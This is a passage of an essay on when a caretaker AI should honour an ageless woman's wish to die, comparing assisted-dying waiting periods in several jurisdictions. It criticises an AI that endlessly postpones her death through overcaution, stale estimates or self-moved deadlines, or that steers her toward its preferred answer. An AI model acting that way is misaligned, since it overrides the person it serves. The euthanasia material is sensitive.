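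*r*, the chance of good news in the next period, should fall with each disappointing period, because each one is evidence that Ada's life cannot improve. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that her life can improve at all and, if it can, a 50 per cent chance that it will do so in any given period. Then *r* starts at 0.4. Each disappointing period halves the odds that improvement is possible, from 4:1 to 2:1 to 1:1 and so on. *r* therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.33, 0.25, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rule lets her die at the sixth review.

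If *r* stays at 0.4, the gain is 3.4 at every review and the rule never lets her die. If the chance really were 40 per cent, she would seldom wait long, because the probability of ten disappointing periods in a row would be only 0.6 per cent. An AI that still puts *r* at 0.4 after ten such periods has almost certainly got it wrong, and it is keeping her trapped because it hasn't revised its estimate in light of what has happened to her.

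The rule also never lets her die if the AI gives life unlimited value, because any chance above zero then justifies any amount of waiting. A very large value has nearly the same effect. If a good life were worth 1,000, waiting would be better whenever *r* was above about 0.1 per cent. An AI could reach such a number simply by counting a good century as 10 and adding up the centuries Ada might live. To avoid this, its designer would have to give distant centuries less weight or cap the total.

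Looking only one period ahead can let Ada die too early, though. Suppose *r* is 0.05 now but will rise to 0.4 next period, when an old friend returns from a long voyage. Waiting is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−1 + 3.4), or about 2.8, so Ada should wait. But an AI can nearly always think of something that might happen next century, so to justify waiting it should have to name the event, give a date, and explain why it expects the event to change her mind.

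### Waiting periods in assisted-dying laws

Legislators who allow assisted dying face a smaller version of this problem when they decide how long a person must wait after asking for it.

| Place | Minimum wait | What the wait separates |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days | First spoken request and prescription |
| New York | 5 days | Writing and filling of the prescription |
| Canada, natural death foreseeable | None since 2021 | |
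| Canada, natural death not foreseeable | 90 days | Start of the first assessment and death |
| Belgium, death not expected soon | 1 month | Written request and death |
| Netherlands | None | |

The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act* requires a terminally ill patient to ask for lethal medication aloud twice, at least 15 days apart, and also in writing. Doctors can skip the wait if she would probably die before it ended. She must be capable of making medical decisions when she asks, but she can withdraw the request "without regard to his or her mental state".

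Canada used to require ten days between a written request and an assisted death. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-7* (Nicol and Tiedemann, 2021) explains why the government dropped this rule for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. The justice minister said that these people had already thought hard before signing, and that the wait needlessly prolonged their suffering. For everyone else, the bill introduced the 90-day wait, which doctors or nurse practitioners can shorten if the person is about to lose the capacity to consent. The 90-day wait is still in the Criminal Code (Government of Canada).

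Critics attacked both changes. Some said 90 days would force people to suffer intolerably. The Christian Legal Fellowship argued that enough applicants change their minds to justify keeping the ten days.

Belgium's euthanasia act of 2002 requires a one-month wait only when the patient is unlikely to die soon. The Dutch act sets no minimum wait, but the doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered. Reaching that judgment can take far longer than a month, as it did for the psychiatric applicants in The Hague.

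Newer laws vary too. New York's took effect in August 2026, and CBS News' *Medical Aid in Dying law takes effect in N.Y* reports that lawmakers added provisions including the five-day wait and a mental health evaluation before the governor signed it. Jersey adopted a law in February 2026 that requires a "voluntary, settled and informed wish", according to Mondaq's *Jersey Assisted Dying Legislation* (2026), but the service will not start before September 2027. Washington State, by contrast, has cut its wait from 15 days to seven, as the Catholic bishops complain in USCCB's *Assisted Suicide States Safeguards*.

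There is little evidence about whether these waits change anyone's mind. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) counts people who received prescriptions, so it omits anyone who dropped out during the 15-day wait. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, 193 were exempt from the wait. The median time from first request to assisted death was 24 days that year, compared with 39 days for 1998–2023. The exemption, which Oregon introduced in 2020, probably explains part of the fall.

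In the same figures, at least 100 of the 637 never took the medication and died of other causes, and the outcome for another 179 was still unknown. Some of the 100 may have changed their minds and others may have become too ill, but some probably wanted the prescription mainly for the reassurance of having the option to die.

Compassion & Choices, which campaigns for aid-in-dying laws, says that more people use them where legislators have shortened the waiting periods. But those places also loosened other rules, such as residency requirements, so we can't attribute the increase to shorter waits alone.

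Canada's two rules fit the arithmetic of stopping fairly well, because someone who may live for decades has more to gain from waiting, and more time to learn something, than someone with weeks left. But scaling the wait in proportion to remaining life would be a mistake in Ada's case. A fifteen-day wait is about 8 per cent of a six-month prognosis, and if Ada had to wait for 8 per cent of an endless life, her wait would never end.

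Ada would not qualify in Oregon, since she has no terminal disease and the statute excludes anyone who applies solely because of age. But an AI could borrow the way these laws end their waiting periods. Once the 15 or 90 days are over, an eligible patient who still asks to die does not have to show that she would learn nothing by waiting another 90 days.

### A date that kept moving

A deadline is no protection if someone else can keep postponing it. When Canada widened its assisted dying law in 2021, it temporarily excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness. The exclusion was to end in March 2023, but Parliament extended it to March 2024 and then to March 2027, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). The government introduced Bill C-41 in October 2026 to remove the expiry date. In November the House of Commons voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to committee,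 according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). Both houses must pass it before 17 March 2027 for it to take effect.

The government's argument rested on more than the irreversibility of death. In CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026), the justice minister points to the lack of medical consensus about whether some mental illnesses are beyond remedy, and worries that people who cannot get treatment might ask to die instead. Both reasons are serious, but unlike a 90-day wait, a wait until experts agree may never end.

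Bill C-41, which would allow people with conditions such as dementia to request an assisted death in advance, also includes a short pause. Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* reports that assessors would have to wait 30 days if they were unsure whether the consent still held. This avoids endless delay only if doubt that remains after the 30 days leads to something other than another pause.

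Fear of losing the option to die can also lead someone to die sooner. Nicol and Tiedemann describe Audrey Parker, a Canadian whose cancer had spread to her brain. Doctors had approved her request for an assisted death, but the law at the time required her to confirm her consent immediately beforehand, and she was afraid of losing the capacity to do so. She died in November 2018, although she would have preferred to wait until after Christmas. Canada now lets people whose natural death is foreseeable waive the final consent, but the waiver lapses if they refuse or resist. Parker would probably have lived longer if her option had been more dependable, which gives Ada's AI a further reason to protect Ada's option.

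### Could something reversible take the place of death?

A designer might hope to avoid the choice by offering Ada suspended animation, a reversible state close to death that would stop her experience until someone woke her. Nobody has revived a human from long-term preservation, though an AI that can keep a body healthy for 400 years might manage it. Suspension would suit Ada if she is weary and wants to experience nothing for a while. But if she wants her life to be complete, suspension would leave its ending up to someone else.

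Suspension also removes the harm that triggers the stopping rule. If a suspended period does Ada no harm, the gain from waiting is 10*r*, which is positive for any chance of good news, so the AI would never let her die. The AI would also learn less than if she were awake. It could discover a new treatment or locate a lost friend, but it could not learn whether she would come to enjoy a new way of living.

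An Epicurean would say that, for Ada, endless dreamless suspension is no different from death. But suspension is very different from death if someone may wake her. Suppose the AI wakes her once a century to ask whether she wants to live, and stops asking after the first "yes". Even with only a 5 per cent chance of a "yes" each time, she has about a 64 per cent chance of giving one within 20 wakings. To prevent this, Ada could set the conditions for waking her in advance, along with a date on which the suspension ends in death.

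The AI could instead let Ada die but store a copy of her mind, from which it could later restore her. This is also speculative, and it reduces what Ada loses by dying only if the restored person would be Ada, in which case she has not got the ending she asked for. Otherwise, the copy only lets the AI create a stranger who remembers wanting to die. Friends who missed Ada might want to restore the copy, and a thief could restore it many times. She could ask the AI to destroy it, but that is irreversible too, so an AI following a rule that favours reversible choices would refuse.

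A long withdrawal from activity needs no new technology. Ada could spend ten years without duties, visitors or anyone's expectations, and return whenever she liked. If she came back wanting to live, she had probably needed a rest. But ten years without projects or company could also strengthen a wish to die, so the AI should be cautious if she still wanted to die afterwards. Withdrawal is a useful test when someone may be exhausted, but it doesn't give her what she wants if she wants her life to be over.

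Finally, the AI and Ada could agree on a date after which it will follow whatever the current Ada asks. Death would still be irreversible, but the date limits how long she might have to live when she doesn't want to. It also assures her that she will have the option of dying, which seems to have helped some of the Belgian psychiatric patients to go on living. She couldn't rely on that assurance if the AI could move the date by itself, so only she should be able to postpone it.

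### How much unwanted life is one good life worth?

If 100 people in Ada's position all followed the four reviews in the first table, about 57 of them would find a life worth 10 within three periods. The other 43 would each have been through three unwanted periods. By the example's values, the waiting would have done much more good than harm.

At the fourth review, one more period would help about two of the remaining 43 people and give the other 41 another period of life they do not want. That is 19 people kept alive unwillingly for each one who benefits, compared with nine at the third review. The rule lets people die when this ratio passes ten to one, because the example assumes that a good life does ten times as much good as an unwanted period does harm. Someone more afraid of wrongful deaths could set the threshold at a hundred to one. More simulation would improve the AI's estimate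 of *r* but would not determine which threshold to use.

People on both sides of the Canadian debate describe these two errors. In CityNews' *'A stab in the back'* (2026), Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic who has lived with mental illness for over fifty years, says the government is not thinking about people whose conditions resist treatment. Sanjeev Sockalingam, a psychiatrist and chief medical officer of a large mental health centre, replies that assessors find it very hard to predict who will recover, and that even the prognosis of people who seem treatment-resistant can change. Tim Holland, a doctor who provides assisted deaths, says that "incurable" is hard to define for physical illness too, and that doctors can define it in both cases.

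The case for limiting postponement is that small harms add up. In the example, the harm of ten unwanted periods equals the value of a good life, but the AI never decides to impose all ten at a single review. The prospect of blame also encourages postponement, because a designer can imagine the outcry over one wrongful death, but nobody will point to a particular review as the cause of a thousand unwanted years. And if the AI has influenced Ada's life throughout the wait, a limit stops it from trying one change after another until she gives the answer it prefers.

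However, a date doesn't change with what the AI learns. It could arrive a month before a discovery that would have made Ada want to live. If she knows the date, she may just wait for it and give new friendships no real chance. The date could also fall on a bad day, though the AI could guard against that by requiring Ada to give the same answer several times over a year.

The objections to a limit are much stronger for psychiatric patients today. Their illness may be shaping their wish to die, the prognosis is uncertain, and some of them have never had good treatment. A deadline could pass before anyone had offered them proper help. The case for a limit in Ada's situation depends on the AI having looked for illness, loneliness and mistakes, and having done what it can about them.

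If Ada can extend the limit but the AI cannot, the AI can still respond to news that arrives near the date by telling her what it has learned and asking her to wait. She may refuse, and she may miss a good life as a result. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable at every review, however small it becomes, has chosen compulsory immortality for Ada and should defend the rule as that, not as a way to break ties.
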